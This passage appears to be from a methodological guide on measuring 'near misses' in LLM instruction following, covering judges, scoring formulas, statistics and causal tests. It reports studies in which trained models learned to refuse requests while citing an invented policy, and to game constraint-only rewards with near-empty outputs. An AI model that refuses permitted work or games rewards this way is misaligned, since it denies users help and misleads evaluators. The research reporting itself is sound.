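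Wen and colleagues consider LLMBar close to saturated, so they built a harder test. It has 842 instructions with about seven outputs each. All the outputs for an instruction come from the same model, which reduces differences in style. Scripts or human annotators determined which requirements each output met, and the judges had to rank the outputs. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the judge's ranking is correct and 0 when it is unrelated to the correct one. The judge compared whole outputs in the third column and checked a list of requirements in the fourth.

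| Judge | LLMBar, adversarial pairs | Ranking by overall comparison | Ranking by requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3% | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1% | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.8% | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 88.1% | 0.133 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 0.054 | 0.238 |

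A good LLMBar score doesn't guarantee a good ranking. The Skywork reward model nearly matched Gemini 3 Flash on LLMBar but did far worse on the harder test.

The judges were also worse at detecting failures than at recognising successes. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 score of 0.882 on requirements that the outputs met, close to people's 0.923, but 0.496 on requirements that the outputs failed, where people scored 0.744 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681. A judge with this weakness will overlook some near misses and make a model look better than it is. Judging got harder as the models that wrote the outputs got stronger.

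Results for small judges vary widely. Judges trained with *VERA* (2026) scored 65.0% at 8 billion parameters and 70.2% at 14 billion on LLMBar's adversarial subsets, well below the Skywork model.

The gap between judges and people has therefore narrowed but not closed. Wen and colleagues report one score for all the adversarial pairs and don't score Neighbor separately, so it's unclear how much the gap has narrowed for near misses. Today's strongest models weren't among their judges and may do better.

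### Score the operation before the other requirements

A checklist replaces one overall verdict with several yes-or-no questions. InFoBench, by Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), is a well-known example. It divides 500 instructions into 2,250 requirements, according to Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*. Its score is the share of all requirements that the outputs meet:

requirement ratio = Σ_i Σ_j r_ij / Σ_i m_i

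Here, m_i is the number of requirements in instruction i, and r_ij is 1 if the output meets requirement j and 0 if it doesn't. So an instruction with ten requirements counts twice as much as one with five. For a single output, the ratio is the number of requirements met divided by the total.

Checklists seem to help judges. In tests by Wen and colleagues, every general model tested with both methods ranked outputs better by checking requirements than by comparing whole outputs. But a score based only on the share of requirements met gives the requested operation, such as paraphrasing, no more weight than a word limit. Suppose the instruction is to paraphrase the ferry sentence in one sentence of at most 25 words, mention both days and leave out any heading. One model returns the input unchanged. Another paraphrases it but uses 28 words: "Because the ferry had broken down on Monday, it was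 not until Wednesday that the only doctor on the island was able to see any of her patients."

| Requirement | Unchanged copy | Long paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a paraphrase of the input text? | No | Yes |
| Is it one sentence? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have at most 25 words? | Yes (23) | No (28) |
| Does it mention both days? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it leave out any heading? | Yes | Yes |
| Requirement ratio | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |

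The near miss gets the same score as a good paraphrase that is three words too long. A model that copied every input would score 80% on a test made up of such items.

One solution is to give an output no credit for its constraints unless it performs the operation:

score = operation × (constraints met / number of constraints)

The operation scores 1 if the model did it and 0 if it didn't. The copy then gets a combined score of 0 × 4/4 = 0%, and the paraphrase gets 1 × 3/4 = 75%. "Partly done" outputs are still counted separately. The evaluator should report the near-miss rate next to the combined score, because the near-miss rate depends only on the first question.

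Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that checked only constraints on wording and format, not the main task. By step 180, the model was getting the full reward, but its median output had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, and some outputs contained little more than the required words. Outputs didn't shrink in this way when the reward also checked the content.

### Ask whether the judge applies the stated criteria

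Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers have adopted LLM judges too quickly. They borrow a distinction from the social sciences, where a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result and valid if it captures what it is supposed to measure. They think researchers have studied judges' reliability at length but neglected their validity. Llama 2 illustrates the difference on the Neighbor pairs, where it gave the same verdict in both orders 87% of the time but was usually wrong.

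The most important criticism here is that judges may not use the criteria in the prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues, who found that models often relied on their own interpretations and confused separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. Given a clear question about the operation, such a judge could still answer based on how well the output reads. Asking it for an explanation wouldn't reliably show which criteria it used, because an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the judge reached its verdict.

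A judge can prefer text that doesn't attempt the task. In an extreme case, described in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a judge's scores to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model learned to refuse requests, cite an invented policy against them and state that the refusal was appropriate. On a creative-writing benchmark whose default judge is GPT-4.1, these outputs beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Models without this training are unlikely to produce such outputs.

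Other studies answer part of the criticism. When Zeng and colleagues added rules to the prompt, the number of Neighbor pairs that GPT-4 got wrong in both orders fell from 41 to 24, so it probably didn't ignore the rules. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers by about 16%, which suggests that judges otherwise shift their criteria from one pair to the next.

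Feng and colleagues also found that people are inconsistent. When answers were similar in quality, human verdicts changed with the order of the answers in 33% of comparisons, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for GPT-5 Chat. But different people judged each order, so the human figure includes ordinary disagreement. Human inconsistency also doesn't make an LLM judge valid. Chehbouni and colleagues cite it to argue that an LLM judge's agreement with human ratings proves little if those ratings are poor. Their argument is weaker for clear-cut questions about instructions, where people can agree as often as they did on LLMBar.

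These general results can't show whether a particular judge recognises near misses. An evaluator can test this by changing the instruction while keeping the output the same, and by separating good writing from task completion. The examples below are invented and use the ferry sentence as the input text.

| Instruction | Output | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into French | The French translation given earlier | Done |
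| Simplify in English | The same French translation | Not done |
| Simplify in English | Ferry broke down Monday. Island only doctor not able see her patients until Wednesday. | Done, but badly written |
| Simplify in English | This sentence explains why patients on an island had to wait for their doctor. | Not done |

If a judge accepts the last output and rejects the clumsy simplification, it is probably judging the writing instead of the operation.

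### Set up the judge and check it against people

For a near-miss rate, the judge needs the instruction, the input text and the output, each with a clear label. It can't recognise a copy without seeing the input text. The first question should be about the operation and include the written standard for it. For a translation, the prompt could be:

> Instruction: Translate into French.
>
> Input text: (the text)
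>
> Output to assess: (the output)
>
> Does the output give the meaning of the input text in French? Answer "yes", "partly" or "no". Answer "no" if it is a copy, a reply, a comment or a translation of some other text. Do not consider style or length.

Questions about constraints can follow in separate prompts. A person should write one question for each operation and use it for every output from every model, so that the standard doesn't change during the test.

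Labels matter because a model used as a judge is also following an instruction about a text, and the text can interfere with that task. When Goldstein and colleagues asked a model to make their test prompts sound more natural, it sometimes followed the prompts instead, for example by writing in capitals or in German. A judge could similarly answer a question in the input text instead of judging the output.

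It also helps to show the judge only what it needs. Goldstein and colleagues compared judges with human verdicts on 305 outputs, 78 of which people had rejected. Gemma 4 31B caught 10 of the 78 when it received the full request and the whole document, and 33 when it received a short description of the request and just the relevant passage. For near misses, this suggests leaving the constraints out of the first question and splitting long documents into matching passages of input and output.

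A longer prompt can make a judge more or less accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a long prompt raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy from 94.8% to 98.0% but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 99.6% to 82.3%. The evaluator should therefore test any change of wording on labelled examples before using it.

If the evaluator also wants to know which of two models does better, the judge should compare each pair of outputs in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the evaluator can record a tie or ask a person to decide.

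The last step is to check the judge against people. The sample should include good outputs and near misses of every type in the catalogue, preferably from the models under test. If a type is rare, the evaluator can make more examples by pairing an input text with a good output for a different instruction, as in the table above. These examples shouldn't be chosen for fooling a judge, as LLMBar's pairs were, since that would exaggerate the judge's error rate. Two people then label each item without seeing the judge's verdict, and settle any disagreements.

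The evaluator should report separately how many near misses the judge accepted and how many good outputs it rejected, because overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness. With the shorter material, Gemma 4 31B agreed with people on 83% of the 305 outputs, but accepting every output would have scored 74%. Gemma accepted 45 of the 78 outputs that people had rejected, and rejected only 6 of the 227 that people had accepted.

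The sample size limits how precisely the evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates. If a judge catches 90 of 100 near misses, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. The evaluator also needs these error rates to correct the near-miss rate calculated from the judge's labels.

Human time is the main constraint. Feng and colleagues' annotators took 7 to 10 minutes to compare two long answers, although judging a single rewritten sentence should take far less. It makes sense for people to label the validation sample, read the outputs marked "partly" and check a few of the rest, while the judge model assesses most of the outputs. Each new judge model or operation needs a new validation sample.

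## Report a rate and compare models

A near-miss rate is the number of outputs that people or a judge labelled as near misses, divided by a total. Two evaluators can get very different rates from the same labels if they divide by different totals.

### State the denominator

Suppose a team asks a model to translate 200 questions. The model produces 12 near misses, and another 28 outputs fail in other ways, such as refusals and broken constraints. The team also tests a matching plain statement for each question, as suggested earlier, and the model translates 160 of the 200 statements correctly. Only 4 of the 12 near misses are on questions whose matching statements the model translated correctly.

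| Denominator | Calculation | Rate | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 12 / 200 | 6% | How often a user gets a near miss |
| Failed outputs | 12 / 40 | 30% | How much of the failure problem is near misses |
| Outputs for items the model can do | 4 / 160 | 2.5% | How often the model misses despite having the ability |

Near misses as a share of all outputs is the best headline figure, because their share of failures can rise while a model improves. For example, if the next version produces 10 near misses and 5 other failures in 200 outputs, near misses fall to 5% of outputs but make up 67% of failures.

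The third rate works like IFFR, which fell sharply with model size in the Qwen tests. In this example, it shows that 8 of the 12 near misses were on questions whose plain versions the model also failed to translate, so the question form may not explain most of them. But the items a model can do vary from model to model, and a weak model may be able to do only the easy ones. A fair comparison of two models on this rate uses only the items both can do.

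Excluding outputs also changes the denominator. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting failures, excludes truncated outputs when it calculates a rate. That is reasonable if the evaluator's own length limit truncated them, but the report should give the number excluded.

### Add a confidence interval

Another 200 questions from the same source probably wouldn't produce exactly 12 near misses. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, using a method that should capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval suits a rate like this one. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of outputs and z = 1.96, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives a formula equivalent to:

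interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 near misses in 200 outputs, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%, with a midpoint of 6.8%. The same 12 near misses as a share of 40 failures give a much wider interval, from 18% to 45%.

The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts the same amount around the observed rate. Here it runs from 2.7% to 9.3%, which is close to the Wilson interval. But when a model has no near misses in 200 outputs, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model never fails, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on simulated and real evaluations and recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail data.

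All these formulas assume that the outputs are independent. If the 200 questions came from 20 exam papers, the questions in one paper may share a style that the model handles badly, and the true uncertainty is then larger than the formulas give. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of 82 scientific papers, deals with this by resampling whole papers. The researchers drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rate. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

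### Correct for the judge's mistakes

If an LLM judge supplied the labels, its rate also includes its errors. The validation sample described earlier gives two figures for these. Sensitivity is the share of true near misses that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. ("Good" here means any output that isn't a near miss.) *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how they produce the judged rate:

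judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge labels 20% of outputs as near misses, catches 70% of the real ones and passes 95% of good outputs. The corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%. As a check, if 231 of 1,000 outputs were near misses, the judge would catch about 162 of them and wrongly flag about 38 of the 769 good outputs, for a total of about 200, or 20%.

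The judge can also overstate the rate of near misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For the judge above, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of about 14%. If 6% of outputs were near misses, the judge would report 8.9%, because false alarms on the many good outputs would outnumber the near misses it overlooked.

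The correction also adds uncertainty, since sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Suppose the 20% comes from 1,000 outputs, and the team measured the judge on 100 near misses and 100 good outputs. A Wilson interval for the judged rate runs from 17.6% to 22.6%. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also includes the uncertainty about the judge, and runs from about 15% to 30%. More than half of the remaining variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so the next labels should go to good outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples of each kind first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label.

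### Know when the correction fails

If the judged rate is below the judge's false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. With a specificity of 95%, a judged rate of 4% becomes −1.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative results to zero, but a zero then means that the rate can't be distinguished from the judge's false alarms. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

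Comparisons between models are more fragile. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested such comparisons on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows what an evaluator would have concluded with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
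|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one validation sample for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a separate sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate sample for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' rates with one shared validation sample made the comparison worse than leaving the rates uncorrected. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, where 0 means the verdicts carry no information. J is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so a small J magnifies every error.

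PPI++ starts from the rate among human-labelled outputs of the model under test, then adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled outputs. When J is low, PPI++ gives those verdicts little weight. It was the only method in the table to put Gemma ahead, though it overestimated the lead. Fiedler prefers PPI++ when people can label outputs from each model and the judge is reasonably good.

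Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the share of failures differs between the validation sample and the test data, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. This helps with near misses, which are often so rare that an evaluator has to add examples to the validation sample.

However, the judge's error rates may well differ between models, because some near misses are easier to spot than others. Suppose a judge catches 90% of copies and 50% of inappropriate replies. It catches 70% of near misses from a model that produces equal numbers of each, but only 50% from a model that produces only inappropriate replies. If both models have a true near-miss rate of 23%, applying the 70% figure to both gives corrected rates of 23% and 16%, so the second model looks better only because its failures are harder to detect.

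The safest approach is to have people label a random sample from each model, add extra near misses if needed, and check sensitivity separately for each type of near miss. Fiedler also recommends reporting whether and how the rate was corrected, along with the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval. These intervals are wide when there are few near misses. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that catches 88% of 30 positive cases, with a Wilson interval from 72% to 96%.

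### Compare models on the same inputs

Two models should also get the same inputs, so that one doesn't have an easier test. Suppose model A has 12 near misses on 200 inputs and model B has 20. Both have near misses on 8 of the inputs, A alone on 4, and B alone on 12. Only the last two numbers help to separate the models. If each model were equally likely to be the one with the near miss on those 16 inputs, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence that A is better. More inputs and a second wording of the instruction would help.

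### Vary the wording

The variants of IFEval prompts mentioned earlier come from *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, which appeared at the language-technology conference ACL in 2026 and calls them "cousin prompts". The researchers had a language model write nine cousins for each of the 541 original prompts, three of each kind:

- A rephrased prompt makes the same request in other words.
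- A prompt with a distractor adds a compatible rule, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The script doesn't score the added rule.
- A reconfigured prompt changes a value or the task, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words".

GPT-5 mini, given the scoring scripts' code, then screened the prompts for mistakes. In a test on 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it caught all but three.

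The study's metric, reliable@k, is strict. For a group of k related prompts:

reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k prompts, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark score is the average over all the groups. For reliable@10, each group contains the original prompt and its nine cousins, so a model that passes nine of the ten gets no credit for that group.

The researchers tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models. GPT-5, the most reliable, scored 95.9% on the original prompts but 78.4% on reliable@10. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. The ranking also changed, with Gemma 3 27B rising from 17th among the open models on the original prompts to 7th on reliable@10.

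Some of the drop comes from the metric itself. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, presumably because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. For four models, the researchers also ran each original prompt ten times with random sampling, which shows how much reliability a model loses even when the prompt stays the same.

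| Model | Original prompt, one run | Original prompt, passed all 10 runs | Passed all 10 related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Changing the prompt lowered every score by at least 12 points more than repeating it did. The changed prompts, or cousins, include new rules and new tasks as well as new wordings. Rewording alone had a fairly small effect on GPT-5, which passed the original and all three rephrased versions in 90.4% of groups.

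An evaluator who tests three wordings of an instruction can report reliable@3 alongside the near-miss rate for each wording. If an output counts as a pass when the model performs the requested operation, reliable@3 is the share of inputs on which the model passes under all three wordings.

### Don't read IFEval as a rewriting test

The cousin-prompt study scores only the format rules, as its researchers acknowledge. IFEval has the same limit. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes its 25 types of rule, such as a ban on commas, which a short program can check. Each prompt combines a task with one or more of these rules, but the program doesn't check whether the response completes the task.

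In one prompt, the model has to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire" and put the whole response in double quotation marks. The program checks only for the quotation marks, so the original sentence passes if the model puts it in them. In another, the model has to translate a sentence about a friend called Werner into German and criticise the sentence, without using the word "schlau" (clever). The unchanged English sentence passes because it doesn't contain "schlau". Both outputs are copies, which are the most basic kind of near miss.

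IFEval also shows how much the choice of denominator matters. GPT-4 followed every rule in 76.9% of prompts but followed 83.6% of individual rules. When the same outputs were scored with a looser check, which also accepts a response if it passes after the program removes asterisks or the first or last line, these figures rose to 79.3% and 85.4%.

A benchmark can have this weakness even when its tasks involve rewriting. The instruction-following questions in *LiveBench* (2024) ask models to paraphrase, simplify or summarise a text, or to write a story from it, but the score measures only whether they followed the added rules.

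In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that, among the frontier models they tested, those that followed more rules tended to give worse answers. They used IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval, and had three LLM judges rate how well each response answered the request, from 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request without a format rule. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than "No." and the digits 0 to 4. This response followed the rule but scored 2.00.

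These ratings can't be converted into a near-miss rate because the judges also considered depth and creativity, so a short but adequate answer could lose points. The result is still a strong reason not to treat a high IFBench score as evidence that a model does the task.

### Sort the newest results by what they measure

The most recent broad comparison, *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on conversations in which the user adds requirements along the way, and scored only the final response. In one part of the benchmark, programs check one to three format rules per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, following every rule in 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. These scores don't measure near misses, because the programs don't check whether the response addresses the user's topic.

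Claude Opus 4.6 came first in the other part, which uses LLM judges to check requirements such as tone and audience. As with other checklists, the score doesn't separate the operation from the other requirements. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking, so Xu and colleagues advise readers to concentrate on the ranking. That is sensible, but judges can agree on a wrong ranking, as they did in Fiedler's biology test, where the raw verdicts of both judges put the wrong model ahead.

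| Test | Recent result | Bearing on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cousin prompts | GPT-5: 78.4% | None; format rules only |
| *ComplexIF*, format rules | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 48.4% | None; format rules only |
| *ComplexIF*, judged requirements | Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first | Mixed with other requirements |
| IFBench with quality ratings | Models that followed more rules tended to answer worse | Indirect |
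| *Inverse IFEval* | Gemini 3 Flash: 80.9% | About half the question types can expose near misses |
| DistractionIF | No model fully reliable, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro | One of five criteria checks the main task |

None of these results is a near-miss rate, and newer models have come out since. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI highlights scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. A model this capable can surely translate a question, but it might sometimes answer the question instead. An evaluator can measure how often this happens with a few hundred paired inputs.

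## Find the cause and test a remedy

A near-miss rate measures how often a model does the wrong thing but not why. A remedy that suits one cause may do nothing for another, so an evaluator who wants to fix the problem should first work out which explanation fits the failures.

### Compare four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not learned the operation | It also fails on plain inputs, whatever the wording | Request the operation on plain statements, with a few worked examples |
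| It falls back on a default task | The near miss resembles what the model returns with no instruction | Remove the instruction and compare the outputs |
| It reads the instruction only as a hint about the form of the answer | The output has the right language or layout, whichever operation the user requested | Request a different operation that calls for the same form |
| The instruction loses influence during generation | The output starts well and goes wrong later, and long outputs fail more often | Mark where each output goes wrong, and vary the length |

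The maths problem about ferry passengers shows how these differ. If the model is told to translate the problem into French and returns "120 passengers", it has probably fallen back on solving problems. If it returns "Le ferry transporte 120 passagers en 3 traversées", it more likely treated the instruction as a hint about form, picking up "French" but not "translate". The evaluator can check this by asking the model to answer the problem in French. If the output is the same for both instructions, the verb made no difference.

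When a model translates a text correctly but then adds "Réponse : 120", the instruction's influence may have weakened by the end of the text, or the question in the text may have triggered the model's default task of answering it. Moving the question to the start of the text would help distinguish these causes, because an answer triggered by the question should then appear earlier.

More than one explanation can apply. A model with poor French might answer a problem it was asked to translate partly because translating it is hard. It therefore makes sense to run the tests on a sample of each type of near miss instead of looking for one cause of them all.

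*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) offers a measure called "instructional accuracy" that helps with the first explanation. It counts an answer as following the instruction if it is the right kind of answer, even if it is wrong. If the task is to name the capital of France, "Lyon" counts but "France is in Europe" doesn't. A model with high instructional accuracy and low ordinary accuracy attempts the right task and does it badly. But the evaluator has to define the right kind of answer narrowly, because if any French text counts as a translation, the French answer about 120 passengers passes.

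### Strip or falsify the instruction

Two older studies made the form explanation well known. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained versions of a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the Super-NaturalInstructions task collection. They trained some versions with the full task definitions and others with stripped ones, which listed only the possible labels for classification tasks and were blank for most other tasks. When tested on new tasks, with the kind of definitions they had been trained on, the versions scored almost the same.

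In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on misleading examples, which had the right format but the wrong answers. With up to 50 training items per task, these models did about as well as those trained on correct examples. With 200 items, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Kung and Peng suggest that much of the benefit of instruction tuning came from learning what an answer should look like. Training on a single item per task raised the share of classification outputs that were valid labels from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from 12.78% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% scored by picking a valid label at random.

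The study doesn't show that the models ignored what they were asked to do. In the test of stripped definitions, every prompt also included two correct examples, which could have shown the model the operation. When the researchers put misleading examples in the test prompts, scores fell for every version. The random baseline applies only to classification, because tasks such as paraphrasing have no list of labels to guess from.

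In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) varied the instructions for a single task, deciding whether one sentence entails another. They wrote more than 30 templates. Some described the task properly, while others asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news, or put an irrelevant remark about boiling fish flakes between the two sentences.

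Most of the models then learned from 4 to 256 examples, and they learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. GPT-3, which saw its examples in the prompt, showed the same pattern. Results with misleading templates varied, but every model did better with proper templates than with at least one kind of misleading template. Joining the two sentences with no other text usually worked much worse.

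A model that scores well on an entailment task with a misleading template is doing a kind of task substitution. One such template asked whether the second sentence was a paraphrase of the first. Webson and Pavlick labelled 30 of the training pairs by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase. A model that followed this template would therefore have said "no" to almost every pair and got about half of the entailment labels wrong.

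The examples are a confound here too, because they taught the models which answers the researchers wanted. The test without examples is the fairest, but only the instruction-tuned T0 models did well enough on it for their results to be informative. The 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading templates as with proper ones. T0++, which was trained on the most data sets, was the only model to score differently with every category of template, though Webson and Pavlick thought it still did too well with the bad ones.

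### Check whether later models do the same

Later models depend more on the wording of the task. Kung and Peng also tested LLaMA and Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model made by tuning LLaMA on 52,000 varied instructions. Each prompt included one example.

| Model | Where the researchers stripped the definitions | Classification, full and stripped | Generation, full and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
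| LLaMA | Training and test | 59.19 and 56.61 | 48.80 and 45.75 |
| Alpaca | Test only | 45.08 and 41.66 | 44.40 and 34.80 |
| Alpaca | Training and test | 59.33 and 56.17 | 48.69 and 45.69 |

Alpaca scored almost ten points lower on generation tasks when tested without the definition, so it had been using the definition. The loss shrank to three points when Alpaca had also been trained on these tasks without definitions, presumably because it had learned to rely on the example.

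The Qwen tests described earlier support the same conclusion, since the largest model rarely gave its usual answer when told to give another. Failures in current models also depend on the kind of instruction. In *MultiVerse*, models most often broke instructions about content and presentation, about when to ask for clarification, and about procedure. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the instructions about clarification, the lowest rate of any model. A model that treated instructions only as hints about form could hardly achieve that rate.

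These results rule out the strong claim that current models ignore what instructions mean, but models may still do so occasionally. An evaluator can check for such a lapse by replacing "translate" in a prompt with an irrelevant verb and seeing whether the output changes.

### Measure attention, then change it

When a model generates a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. If an instruction loses influence during generation, we might expect attention to it to fall. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that, in one part of Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations, attention to the system prompt dropped sharply between turns but stayed roughly level within each turn. This pattern fits a model that stops following its role over a long chat better than one that fails in a single reply.

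An instruction can lose influence even when the model hasn't forgotten it. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), models could repeat earlier instructions almost perfectly but still failed to follow them. Asking a model to repeat its instruction is a quick test for forgetting, but a correct answer doesn't show that the instruction affected the output.

Qi and colleagues, who added constraints to problems that models had already solved, found a pattern in the other direction. They compared successful and failed outputs from seven models on maths problems. At each step of generation, they found the smallest set of tokens that received half of the attention, then calculated:

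constraint attention score = (constraint tokens' share of that set) / (constraint tokens' share of the whole context)

Suppose ten tokens receive half the attention, and three of them belong to constraints. If constraints make up 60 of the 400 tokens in the context, the score is 0.30 / 0.15 = 2, so constraints are twice as common among the high-attention tokens as in the context. The researchers averaged this score over the last four layers of each model. Failed outputs scored higher at most steps, and the gap grew towards the end.

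Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to constraints interferes with reasoning. But the reasoning errors could come first, and the model could then attend more to the constraints because they are the easiest part to satisfy. Or harder problems may cause both the errors and the extra attention. Part of the rise could also come from how the score is calculated. If the context includes the output so far, it might grow from 400 to 800 tokens, and the same attention would then give a score of 4. Longer failed outputs would therefore tend to have higher scores late in generation.

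The same study contains a better example of testing a cause. To check whether longer prompts explained the failures, the researchers reworded the problems to be as long as the constrained versions, without adding constraints. Six models solved 92.6–97.9% of these, compared with 86.5–91.3% of the constrained versions, so length explains only part of the drop.

The equivalent test for attention is to change the attention weights and see whether the outputs change. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) uses a method that raises attention to chosen parts of the prompt only when it falls below a set level. The method improved instruction following in seven models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with two other methods, one of which adds the same boost throughout the model.

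These results don't contradict the analysis by Qi and colleagues, because a model can give too little attention to one part of an instruction and too much to another. An informative experiment for near misses would boost attention only to the words that name the operation, such as "translate into French", and then only to the constraints. If the first change reduced near misses and the second increased them, that would be good evidence that the two parts compete for attention.

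*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that boosting attention to the user's whole message helped models use the supplied text but lowered their scores on DROP, a reading test that often involves arithmetic.

### Look for a signal inside the model

Researchers also look for signs of success or failure in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They usually train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the output will follow the instruction.

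*Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) reports a signal of this kind that predicted success on new tasks but was close to chance on new types of instruction. A probe that works for word limits may therefore not work for keywords, let alone translation.

A probe shows only that information is present. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a probe that detects a plural subject, which doesn't establish that the model uses this information to choose "run" over "runs". Heo and colleagues therefore also shifted the activations along the direction they had found and compared this with shifts in random directions. Shifting along their direction raised the success rate by 2 to 6 points. The signal evidently has some influence, but most failures must have other causes or need a different correction.

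Rocchetti and Ferrara argue against a general instruction-following mechanism in *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (2026). They trained probes on nine tasks, such as keeping to a word count or writing in a formal style, using three models with up to 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on all nine tasks was less accurate than the average of the nine specialised probes (0.72 against 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.63 against 0.71 for the smallest model). Probes also transferred poorly between unrelated tasks. Heo and colleagues also found that the signal doesn't carry over to new types of instruction.

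Their claim that models don't plan compliance in advance is less convincing. The probes were near chance before the response began and became accurate once it was under way. But the researchers ran a fixed set of responses through the model under test, and many of these came from other models or existing text collections. The model's activations before a response can't show whether text from another source will follow the instruction, so the result doesn't refute Heo and colleagues.

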